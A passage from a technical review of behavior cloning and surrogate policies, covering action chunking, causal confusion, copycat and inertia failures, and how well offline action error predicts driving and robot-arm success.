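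For systems unstable in open loop, Zhang and colleagues instead add noise to the actions the teacher carries out but record the actions it intended. The noise pushes the state off its usual path, so the recordings show how the teacher corrects deviations. In the first example, if the recorded states had a root mean square of 1 instead of 0.01, the error of the surrogate −0.1x would rise from 0.006 to 0.6. The error of −0.7x + 0.01 would stay at 0.01, so the right surrogate would now have the lower squared error.

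If the system and policies are smooth and half the episodes have noise of size σ added to the actions, the squared trajectory error is at most of order T/σ² times the squared action error on this mix of episodes. The clean episodes are necessary because noise can shift the average path, so a surrogate fitted only to noisy episodes may be inaccurate on the path without noise. In HalfCheetah, noise of about 0.4 on actions that range from −1 to 1 improved the surrogates when the labels were the intended actions, but performance collapsed when the labels included the noise.

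### How often do systems damp an error?

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests the stability condition on 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. At each sampled state, Goyal changed one action by about a trained policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and measured how the gap between the original and disturbed trajectories developed over 24 steps.

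The gap clearly grew, fast enough to at least double, in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the dataset. It clearly shrank, fast enough to at least halve, in at most 5.5% of states in any dataset. In most of the remaining states, the change was too small to count either way. Over the first eight steps alone, the gap clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states, so errors tended to grow quickly and then level off.

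Goyal also let the policy choose a new action at every step after the disturbance. This often stopped the gap from growing but rarely made it shrink. So the strong damping that Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes seems uncommon in these tasks, even though chunking is widely used for them. The leveling off may be enough to keep long chunks from doing much harm.

### Does chunking help mainly by limiting compounding error?

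*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested a different explanation for why chunking works. A human demonstrator may pause for a second before inserting a part. A policy that sees only the last two camera frames can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may wait forever. Executing a long chunk of actions gets it past the pause.

A furniture assembly experiment used two scripted teachers to separate this effect from compounding error. One chose its actions from the current and previous states, which the policy could also see. The other added pauses and hidden plans. The policies predicted 15 actions at a time but carried out between 1 and 15 of them before observing the state again. With 200 demonstrations from the first teacher, carrying out one action at a time worked best. With the second teacher, as with human demonstrators, an intermediate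 number worked best. Three other tasks showed the same contrast between scripted and human teachers.

They then used expert corrections to reduce compounding error directly. They let the policy act, marked where each failed episode went wrong, and had the scripted teacher finish the task from there. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections to the training data. If chunking helped mainly by limiting compounding error, the corrections should have made short chunks much more competitive. The corrections produced no noticeable shift for the teacher with pauses and only a slight one for the other teacher.

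The test is less conclusive for the teacher with pauses, because its corrections contained the same hidden behavior and could not resolve the policy's uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues therefore also gave the policies a longer history. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of episodes. The best policy that saw two frames carried out six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%.

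Compounding error did matter when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations from the teacher without hidden behavior, carrying out four actions at a time worked best. Scarce data may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on Tool Hang, where they had 50 or 100 episodes. Zeng and colleagues suggest another possible reason. The Tool Hang teacher succeeded only about 70% of the time, and keeping only its successful episodes may have made the recorded behavior depend on information the surrogate lacked.

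*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives compounding error a larger role but explains the benefit of chunking differently. It tests "delayed" policies, which choose a new action at every step, and so make as many decisions as ordinary policies, but base each action on an observation from several steps earlier. Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, ordinary policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%.

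Their explanation is that older observations come from earlier in the episode, when less error had accumulated. For systems that don't amplify differences in state or action, they proved that an ordinary policy's loss can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps. With a chunk or delay of k steps, the bound is of order $(k+1)^{T/k}$ times the error on the demonstrations. For 100 steps and k = 8, these factors are about 10³⁰ and 10¹², so even the smaller bound is too large to be useful in practice.

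Delay accounted for only part of the benefit of chunking on Tool Hang, where ordinary policies succeeded 28.0% of the time, delayed ones 51.6% and chunked ones 75.2%. Choosing a random delay at each step brought the success rate to 71.8%, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to combining predictions from observations of different ages, much as an ensemble combines several models.

A surrogate of a trained network is usually in a better position than a robot learning from people, because the network typically chooses its action from an input the surrogate also sees and can supply thousands of episodes. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that looking at the state at every step is best under these conditions. A surrogate too small to copy its teacher will still make errors and might benefit from chunking, but none of these studies tested one.

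## Can a surrogate match the teacher's actions by relying on the wrong cues?

A surrogate learns to rely on features that predict the teacher's actions, which may not be the features the teacher responds to. This may barely reduce its accuracy on recordings of the teacher. But once the surrogate acts, its own choices can change the features it relies on, so that they no longer predict what the teacher would do.

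### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but the first network learns to brake only when the light is already on. It treats an effect of braking as its cause, an error known as causal confusion.

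Suppose the driver brakes for one stretch of 20 frames in every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two of every 200 frames: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. Its action agreement is therefore 99%. But if a surrogate drives by this rule, the light never comes on, so the car never brakes.

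*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out that the light predicts braking because the two have a common cause. A pedestrian in the road makes the driver brake now, which turns on the light, and also makes the driver keep braking in the next frame. This correlation holds in any recording of the same driver, so testing on held-out recordings won't reveal whether the surrogate relies on the light. When the surrogate drives, the light depends on the surrogate's own actions and no longer carries information about the pedestrian.

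In the Cart Pole example of distribution shift, the surrogate reached pole angles that were rare in the recordings. Here the critical situation, a pedestrian ahead and the light off, occurs in the recordings every time the driver starts to brake, but it has little weight in the average because it lasts only one frame. A small decision tree may be especially prone to this error, since a single split on the light gives 99% agreement, while detecting a pedestrian in the way could take several splits.

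### More information, worse play

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on surrogates of agents trained by reinforcement learning, in Mountain Car, Hopper and three Atari games. They fitted two versions of each surrogate, with the same architecture and recordings. One version received the teacher's previous action, as an extra number in the state or as a symbol drawn on the screen. For the other version, they replaced the extra number with random noise or left the screen unchanged.

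Both versions reached nearly zero error on held-out recordings. The returns of surrogates that weren't given the previous action approached the teacher's as the number of recordings grew, while surrogates that were given it needed far more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the version given the previous action had the lower held-out loss but also the lower return.

The paper also cites a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where one network received the car's past positions and another did not. The network with the history predicted held-out actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but when driving, it covered about half the distance the other did and needed more than twice as many interventions.

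Statistics on the recordings may not reveal which features cause the teacher's actions. In Mountain Car, the two variables the teacher used carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about its action, and the previous action, which it did not use, carried 0.65. Controlling for the previous state and action left almost no information in any of the three, because the past determines the current state in this task.

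An intervention can show whether a cue causes the teacher's actions. If someone switches the brake light on and off by hand and the driver's braking doesn't change, the light doesn't cause the braking. De Haan and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a model that predicts the teacher's actions correctly under all such interventions must have identified the right causes. They also trained a network that could act on any subset of the features, then compared subsets by running it with each one in the environment. In Mountain Car and Hopper, this method found the right features within tens of episodes.

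### Copying the previous action

A surrogate can copy the teacher's previous action even if its input doesn't explicitly include that action. Two successive observations often reveal it, because they show how the car or robot just moved. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use the example of a car that waits at a red light for 100 steps and then drives for 100. A policy that repeats the teacher's last action is right at 199 of the 200 steps, but when it drives by itself, it never starts. Wen, Lin and colleagues expect copying when the teacher's actions change slowly and the observations reveal the previous one.

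Wen and colleagues tested this in six simulated robot tasks. The teachers learned from the full state, while the surrogates saw only the positions from the last two observations. To detect copying of past actions, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, the surrogate's actions were easier to predict than the teacher's, with a squared error about 3 times lower in HalfCheetah, 8 times lower in Hopper and nearly 40 times lower in Humanoid, a simulated human body. Some HalfCheetah surrogates never started moving.

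The extra observation also helped the surrogates by letting them infer the missing velocities. In five of the six tasks, surrogates with two observations achieved higher returns than surrogates with one. In Walker2d, for example, return rose from 363 to 592, though the teacher's was 2,428.

To test whether copying the previous action was holding the surrogates back, Wen and colleagues trained other surrogates with a penalty for retaining information about that action, except for information it shares with the current one. In Hopper, the penalty raised the squared error on held-out actions more than tenfold, from 0.00089 to 0.00948. But return more than doubled, from 293 to 683, compared with the teacher's 1,780. Further limiting the information that the network could use raised return to 1,086.

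### Cars that stay stopped

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar failure in the driving simulator CARLA. Their surrogates learned from a scripted driver and received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a stationary car almost always stays still in the next frame, so a speed of zero predicts no throttle. A surrogate that learns this correlation may stop at a red light and never start again, a failure they call the inertia problem.

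Codevilla and colleagues counted failures in which the car did not try to move for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common with more training data. In an unfamiliar town with no traffic and unfamiliar weather, a surrogate trained on 10 hours of driving reached its destination in 91% of episodes. With 100 hours, it succeeded in 55%, and the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Codevilla and colleagues attribute this to the recordings growing faster in size than in variety.

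With more data, however, success rose from 66% to 72% in the same empty town when the weather was familiar. Timeouts can also have causes other than inertia.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues to speed instead of depending on the speed input. With 10 hours of data, this raised the success rate in the unfamiliar town and weather from 66% to 90% without traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

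### Do current policies still have these problems?

Recent driving policies still sometimes get worse when they receive more information. *DriveMLP* (2026) tested planners with and without the car's own state as an input. Adding this input slightly lowered one network's driving score under behavior cloning, from 54.9 to 53.6, but raised it under reinforcement learning, from 78.8 to 90.4. It also lowered the score of a larger cloned network from 61.3 to 54.8. This fits the causal explanation, since reinforcement learning trains a planner on the results of its own actions, including those that rely on a bad cue.

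It is less clear whether inertia is still common. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) measured how long eight driving models stood still on simulated routes. UniAD and VAD, two widely cited models, were stationary 46% and 48% of the time, compared with 20% for a rule-based driver. But two strong recent models, TFv6 and SparseDriveV2, were stationary only 20% and 7% of the time. The study doesn't establish why the cars stopped, so UniAD and VAD may have been stuck for reasons other than inertia.

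For robots, the answer depends on the kind of policy. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test of how well past actions predict the next one. Policies trained by ordinary regression still copied their past actions. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, chose actions that were 10 to 100 times less predictable than the demonstrator's. Torne and colleagues interpret this as too little use of the past, although the randomness in generating actions may also contribute.

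Diffusion policies can still pick up misleading cues from a long history. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained them on four real-robot tasks that require memory. Average success was 14.4% when the policy saw only the current observation and 12.8% when it also saw past ones. In a task of moving marshmallows, the policy that saw past observations sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

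In a simulated task, Mark and colleagues also trained a policy to report how many buttons of a password it had already pressed, which is what it needed to remember. This improved its count on held-out demonstrations. But on the policy's own episodes, the accuracy of the count fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations covered too few of the histories the policy would encounter. In a task with mugs, a policy with a plain history matched their method once it had enough demonstrations.

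Misleading cues can also come from the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. Every training episode for one task began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one first. When the tests departed from this pattern, the policies lost track of which steps were complete.

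### Wrong cues in readable rules

If the surrogate is meant to explain the teacher, a wrong cue is a problem even when the surrogate performs well. Someone who reads the rule "brake if the light is on" would conclude that covering the light would stop the driver from braking. Letting the surrogate drive would expose this error. But another surrogate might brake for a pedestrian's shadow while the teacher brakes for the pedestrian. If the shadow and the pedestrian always appear together, the surrogate will drive well, because its actions don't affect the link between them. So even a surrogate that reproduces the teacher's trajectories can have rules that name features the teacher does not use.

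Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, directly tested whether surrogates relied on the wrong cues. Their teacher was Rainbow, an improved DQN that takes only pixels as input. The surrogates were decision trees that used each object's position, velocity and appearance. Across 13 games, their agreement with Rainbow on held-out data ranged from 74% to 99%.

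In the tree for the game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, the first three levels all concern the paddle. Sieusahai and Guzdial find it intuitive that the tree chooses left again when the paddle is already moving left. But a surrogate that copied the previous action would follow the same rule, because the paddle's velocity reveals that action. We can't tell from the tree alone whether Rainbow chooses its actions this way.

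To find out whether Rainbow used the same features as the surrogate, Sieusahai and Guzdial altered those features and watched for a change in its action. For this check, they replaced the single tree with an ensemble of 100 trees and proceeded as follows:

1. They ranked the objects in a state by Shapley value, a measure of how much each feature moves the surrogate's prediction away from its average, and selected the top 10%.
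2. They swapped the features of these objects with values from other recorded states, which gave 800 altered versions of the state.
3. They kept the version that most reduced the surrogate's confidence in its original action.
4. They gave this version to Rainbow and recorded whether its action changed.

Rainbow changed its action in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in the game Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. Each change is evidence that Rainbow responds to something about the altered objects, which agreement on recordings could not show. When Rainbow kept its action, the surrogate may have given those objects too much weight, although Rainbow's preferences could have shifted without changing its choice.

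The check can't establish that the surrogate and Rainbow choose actions in the same way. It alters several features at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Sieusahai and Guzdial report only whether Rainbow's action changed, not whether it changed to the action the surrogate predicted. The check also can't detect features that Rainbow uses but the surrogate doesn't. Because the check used the ensemble, it didn't directly test the single tree that a person would read.

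The most serious gap is the lack of a control. Sieusahai and Guzdial do not report how often Rainbow changed its action when they altered objects that the surrogate treated as unimportant. An agent whose Q-values are close together may change its action after almost any alteration, especially if the swap creates a screen that never occurs in the game. If altering the unimportant objects also changed Rainbow's action about 70% of the time, the result would provide no evidence that Rainbow and the surrogate rely on the same features.

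The results give some reason to suspect that it can. Across the 13 games, the rank correlation between the surrogate's agreement with Rainbow and the share of cases in which Rainbow changed its action was only 0.08. In Asterix, the surrogate agreed with Rainbow on 96% of states, yet Rainbow changed its action least often. In Boxing, agreement was lowest, at 74%, but Rainbow changed its action in 86% of cases. Either agreement on actions is weak evidence of shared cues in these games, or the check mostly measures how easily each agent is disturbed.

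## Do offline error measures predict how driving and robot policies behave?

The experiments on surrogates of trained agents compared only a few models each, so they provide little evidence about how closely error and behavior are related in general. Research on driving and robotics has larger samples. Tests on roads and robots are slow, so several studies have scored dozens of policies on both these tests and recorded data to see whether error on recordings could replace the tests. The demonstrator is usually a person or a scripted expert instead of a trained network, but most of the policies learn by behavior cloning, as a surrogate fitted to actions does.

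### Steering in a simulated town

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator. The networks differed in training data, number of layers, loss function and other settings. Each controlled only the steering, while the scripted expert supplied the throttle and brake. The researchers tested each network at several points in its training, on 25 trips each time, and compared its success rate with its steering error on recordings. To focus on networks that drove well, they dropped the half with the highest error.

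In an unfamiliar town, squared error had an absolute correlation of only 0.39 with success when measured on standard recordings, taken from a forward-facing camera while the expert drove normally. The correlation rose to 0.54 with noise added to the expert's actions, and to 0.77 with two more cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right. Noise pushes the car off course, and a side camera shows roughly what the forward camera would see if the car had veered off course. Both kinds of recording therefore test whether a network can recover, which the expert's normal driving rarely does.

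Other error measures also did better than squared error, even on the standard recordings. Absolute error reached 0.61. Sorting each angle into left, straight or right and counting wrong categories reached 0.65. Thresholded relative error, which reached 0.64, counts the frames in which the predicted angle â misses the expert's angle a by at least a fixed fraction α of its size:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{|\hat a_i-a_i|\ge\alpha|a_i|\}$$

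This allows almost no error on a straight road but more in a curve, and a huge error counts no more than a moderate one.

Codevilla and colleagues also found that adding up errors over time did not improve the correlation with driving performance, though they had reason to expect it would. Suppose one network's steering is off by 1 degree, alternating between left and right, and another's is always off by 1 degree to the left. Their average absolute errors are equal, but over ten frames the first network's errors cancel out, while the second's add up to 10 degrees and may take the car off the road. One possible reason the sum did not help is that it ignores feedback. When a network drifts left, its camera will show the curb approaching and the network may steer back, but the recordings contain only the expert's view.

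They then simulated a developer choosing between settings. For each of six settings, such as the loss function, they checked in two towns whether the network with the lowest error also drove best. The network with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 comparisons, and the one with the lowest thresholded relative error (α = 0.1) did so in 10. Each comparison had two to four options, so a random choice would have been right about five times, almost as often as squared error. The 12 comparisons are not fully independent, because the same network seems to appear in those for four of the six settings.

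Two networks had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, the second network's steering looked much like the first's except for a large, brief error in a turn, which an average can hide.

### Choosing which version of a policy to keep

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and in supervised learning people normally keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data (the validation loss). Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, tested this rule on simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations. They ran each saved version on its task 50 times. The version with the lowest validation loss had a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative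 terms, than the best version. Choosing the last saved version instead was no more reliable.

Some of this gap is due to chance. If 40 versions of a policy all have a true success rate of 50%, the luckiest will score about 65% in 50 attempts, and a typical version will seem 23% worse than that one. Chance could therefore explain the smaller drops, but not a drop of 100%.

### Newer measures for driving

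The measures that best predicted driving performance in 2018 predicted it less well on harder routes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared 82 driving models on 36 longer CARLA routes. It measured performance by the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of a route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. Thresholded relative error had a correlation of 0.56 with this score, and the left-straight-right measure had a correlation of 0.22.

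Aich and colleagues' own measure gives more weight to frames where the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and use the variance of its predictions as the weight. This raised the correlation to 0.69, an improvement of 0.08 over the best earlier measure. Applying one model's weights to all the others worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.67 using one model's weights and 0.73 using another's. So the weights seem to work mainly by picking out difficult frames, rather than by showing which models are more uncertain.

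The formula's coefficients were optimized, and if this was done on the same 82 models, 0.69 is somewhat too favorable. In a test with a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian walkway, plain action error predicted the Driving Score better than the weighted version did.

Another approach is to stop comparing the policy with the demonstrator and judge its plan directly. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes the path that a model plans for the next four seconds and checks it against recorded traffic. It is still an open-loop test, because the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the model does. The score is

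$$\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

where NC stands for avoiding collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for models that had also driven in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. For the eight models with both an open-loop score and a Bench2Drive Driving Score, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90. Plain distance from the demonstrator's path predicted the Driving Score much less well, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven models, which is not statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest distance of the seven but the second-worst Driving Score.

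With only eight models, a rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.90 runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. The models also differ in sensors, networks and training data, and most of the Driving Scores come from single runs, although scores can vary by about 5 points between runs. Aich and colleagues found that NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well than their own measure in their CARLA tests.

NAVSIM ordered 3 of the 28 pairs of models wrongly. Two of these involve SafeDrive, which came third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Wang and colleagues argue that Bench2Drive penalized SafeDrive, which had the best safety scores, for driving cautiously and slowly, but their own data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive scored higher on progress than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt (84.3, against 82.3 and 81.8). Also, the version of Bench2Drive they used counts slow driving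 in a separate efficiency measure, not in the Driving Score.

In a 2025 report from the driving company Waymo, open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular power law as data and computing power grew within one family of networks, but the relationship did not hold across different architectures. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's wider move toward closed-loop tests and benchmarks like NAVSIM, and concludes that distance errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

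### 930 attempts with a real robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, ran the most detailed test on physical hardware. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy learned the task from 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 human demonstrations. ACT predicts a chunk of actions by ordinary regression, and Diffusion Policy produces one by gradually removing noise. SmolVLA and π0.5 produce actions similarly to Diffusion Policy, but start from models already trained on other data. Cowling also trained Diffusion Policies on "trimmed" demonstrations, which left out the idle moments before the person began to move.

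Cowling scored 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on a robot arm. The score was action error, the mean absolute difference between the joint positions the policy commanded and those in the demonstration. Within each kind of policy, policies with lower error tended to succeed more often. But error also fell steadily as the number of training demonstrations grew, with rank correlations of −0.95 to −0.99, so it might have predicted success only because policies trained on more demonstrations did better.

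To check this, Cowling simulated results in which a policy's chance of success depended only on its number of demonstrations. Cowling also compared policies trained on the same demonstrations that differed only in random seed.

| Policy | Correlation of error with success | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among policies with the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
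| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

Error therefore predicted success about as well as the number of demonstrations would have. None of the correlations in the last column is statistically significant, but that column is a weak test. Most policies had only ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The success rates of ACT policies trained on the same demonstrations also differed by no more than chance, so there was little for any measure to predict.

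### The arm that never moved

Across different kinds of policy, lower error went with less success. Among those trained on 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

Part of this reversal comes from how Cowling measured error. Cowling averaged each policy's error over the steps it carries out before observing again, which is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 100 for ACT. Actions further in the future are harder to predict, so ACT would have a larger average error even if it predicted each future step as accurately as Diffusion Policy. Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly, because their errors are averaged over the same number of steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA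 succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

SmolVLA and π0.5 differed almost entirely because SmolVLA often failed to start. Its arm never left the resting position in 47% of attempts overall, whereas π0.5 always moved. After training on 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% of the attempts in which it moved. The untrimmed Diffusion Policy stayed at rest in 96% of its attempts, and three of the four or five in which it moved succeeded.

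Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure because the person always moved eventually. The most similar frames are the idle ones at the start, where holding still is correct. A policy that never moves is right on all of those frames and wrong only where the movement begins, like the cars with the inertia problem. When Cowling trimmed the idle frames from the training data, matched Diffusion Policies went from 2 successes in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. Their error on held-out data, trimmed in the same way, was slightly higher than before.

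The idle frames explain only part of the failure to start, because the room was also darker during the tests than during the demonstrations. Untrimmed Diffusion Policies started in 16 of 50 attempts in brighter light, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Recordings made under the original conditions don't capture this kind of change either.

For SmolVLA, error had little relation to how often the arm started (a rank correlation of −0.18) but was strongly related to success once it had started (−0.81). Cowling concludes that error is informative when the arm starts. That conclusion may be too strong, because ACT always started and its correlation of −0.88 was no stronger than the number of demonstrations would produce. The same might be true of SmolVLA's −0.81, for which Cowling does not report this check.

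These results come from one task, on one robot arm, in one laboratory. Policies may fail to start less often in tasks where demonstrators begin immediately, so the 3 successes in 110 attempts illustrate how far offline error can mislead but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### The loss of a generative policy is not the error of its actions

For ACT, the validation loss is itself an error in the actions. For Diffusion Policy it measures something else. During training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk of actions a, mixes it with random noise z, and asks the network to work out what the noise was. In a common notation, the loss is

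$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z-\hat z(\alpha_k a+\sigma_k z,\;k,\;o)\big\rVert^2$$

where o is the observation, k is the noise level, and α and σ set the proportions of action and noise at that level. The loss is an average over all noise levels. When the policy acts, it starts from pure noise and removes it in a series of steps, and only the final result reaches the robot. SmolVLA and π0.5 use a close relative of this method.

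Cowling measured the loss on held-out demonstrations and the error of the policies' actions throughout training, and found that the loss rose while action error stayed level or fell. For untrimmed Diffusion Policies, the loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its value at the first saved version, while action error stayed level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with many. For SmolVLA, the loss at least doubled while action error fell by up to 12%. The loss was lowest at the first saved version in every one of these runs, so a developer who chose the stopping point by lowest loss would have stopped a tenth of the way through training.

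Cowling's explanation is that the network memorizes its training actions. Given a noisy version of an action that wasn't in the training data, it predicts something closer to one that was. This prediction is wrong at many noise levels, which raises the loss. But after all the denoising steps, the network produces a training action that suits the situation, and this may be close to what the person did.

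Loss on the training demonstrations is misleading in another way, because a policy trained on only 12 demonstrations can fit them almost perfectly. It then has the lowest training loss but the least success. Across different numbers of demonstrations, training loss correlated positively with success for ACT, SmolVLA and π0.5 (+0.51 to +0.86), so policies with lower loss tended to succeed less.

### A larger study that found error useful

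In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about action error. They trained policies for a two-armed robot on 7,000 hours of demonstrations, varying the architecture, batch size and training length. They then ran each policy 50 times on each of three real tasks: throwing bottles into a bin, loading a dish rack and turning mugs upright.

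Action error on held-out data correlated significantly with real-world performance, and more strongly than any other offline measure tested. Training loss also correlated significantly with performance, but validation loss did not. For one policy, validation loss fell and then rose while performance kept improving, which is evidence that a rising validation loss need not mean worse behavior. Cowling could not provide this evidence, having tested only final versions on the arm.

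The two studies agree that validation loss is a poor guide for generative policies. They also agree that action error tends to fall as success rises. Their difference over how useful action error is has several likely sources:

- **What varied.** Allshire and colleagues compared policies of very different quality. Average progress on the tasks ranged from 12% to 68% across architectures alone. Cowling's hardest test compared near-identical policies, whose errors differed by only about 1% for SmolVLA.
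- **How they measured error.** All of Allshire and colleagues' policies predicted 30 steps, so differences in horizon could not distort the comparison.
- **What they controlled for.** Longer training and larger batches improved performance, and may have lowered action error as well. Allshire and colleagues do not test whether error predicts anything beyond the amount of training, which is the check that removed the effect in Cowling's data.
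- **How policies failed.** Cowling's reversal depended largely on arms that never moved. If this was rare in the larger study, error had less to miss.

The two studies may disagree about training loss because they used data differently. Cowling compared policies trained on different amounts of data, and a policy can reach a low training loss by memorizing a small dataset. Allshire and colleagues used the same large dataset throughout, so a lower training loss was more likely to reflect a better policy.

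They also warn that running a diffusion policy with fewer noise-removal steps lowers its action error without improving its performance. Presumably, fewer steps bring its output closer to the average of the possible actions, as with the car that steered straight at the obstacle. Error is therefore comparable only between policies that use the same number of steps. They say offline measures can't reliably predict success rates or reveal how a policy fails, so they use simulation for that. Across 12 trained policies, success in their simulator correlated with success on the real robot at 0.85.

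### Scoring only the critical moments

Most of a robot's recorded movement is travel between places, where many paths are equally good. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a gripper moving a bottle. The gripper can lift the bottle higher than the human demonstrator did and still succeed, but it has to line up precisely with the bottle's neck to grasp it. Because travel also produces most of the error, the average error over the whole recording mainly measures differences that don't affect whether the robot succeeds.

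Their measure works in three steps:

1. An AI model watches each held-out recording and marks the intervals where precision matters, such as making contact, grasping and inserting. It has general criteria but no examples from the task.
2. The policy's overlapping predictions are combined in the same way as when the robot runs.
3. The squared error is computed only within the marked intervals, after a small adjustment for actions that come slightly early or late.

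Huang and colleagues compared 27 policies on 49 simulated tasks. The new measure had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for ordinary squared error. The policy with the lowest squared error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often than the best policy, whereas the policy with the lowest error on the new measure was the best one. Restricting the error to critical intervals alone moved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, which was most of the gain. Adjusting for movement size instead improved it only slightly, so the benefit does not come merely from critical movements being small.

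The two measures differed most among five policies trained on different amounts of data. Ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, ranking the policies nearly backwards, while the new measure had a correlation of −0.70. In Cowling's experiment, more data lowered the error of every kind of policy, so the direction of this relationship can differ between settings. Among versions saved at different points in one training run, both measures ranked success perfectly. Mandlekar and colleagues had much worse results with validation loss, although their policies and tasks were also different.

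The results on real robots are less certain, because each correlation rests on only four policies. The new measure had a better rank correlation than ordinary error in five of the eight combinations of task and test condition, the same in two and a worse one in one. It was least reliable for folding a towel and unplugging a plug, where different people had recorded the training and validation data. A policy that has learned one person's style will have a high error against another's, even if it does the task well. In simulated tasks absent from training, the new measure's correlation was −0.69, and the policy selected with it was still 12 percentage points worse than the best.

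Scoring critical moments also doesn't solve the problem of the arm that never moves. It stops rewarding a policy for sitting still during the idle frames, but it doesn't test whether the policy can start the task, because every marked interval begins with the arm already in the middle of it. Cowling proposes a separate offline test that would show the policy the opening frames of each held-out demonstration, with the arm still at rest, and check whether its predicted actions would move the arm within the first second.

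## How should one measure whether a surrogate behaves like its teacher?

The driving and robot studies tested whether offline error predicts success, but a surrogate meant to reproduce its teacher should also fail where the teacher fails. Researchers who fit surrogates to trained networks, unlike those who copy human demonstrators, can query the teacher in any state and run it and the surrogate from the same starting point as often as they like.

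### Why agreement and return are not enough

In the LunarLander example from the first section, Qian and colleagues fitted a decision tree and a logistic regression to a DQN. The tree agreed with the DQN slightly more often than the regression did, but it earned 45.6% of the DQN's return, while the regression earned 198.4%. Neither return is close to the DQN's, so neither surrogate reproduced its behavior. The tree came closer, at 54 percentage points below the DQN's return, compared with 98 above for the regression.

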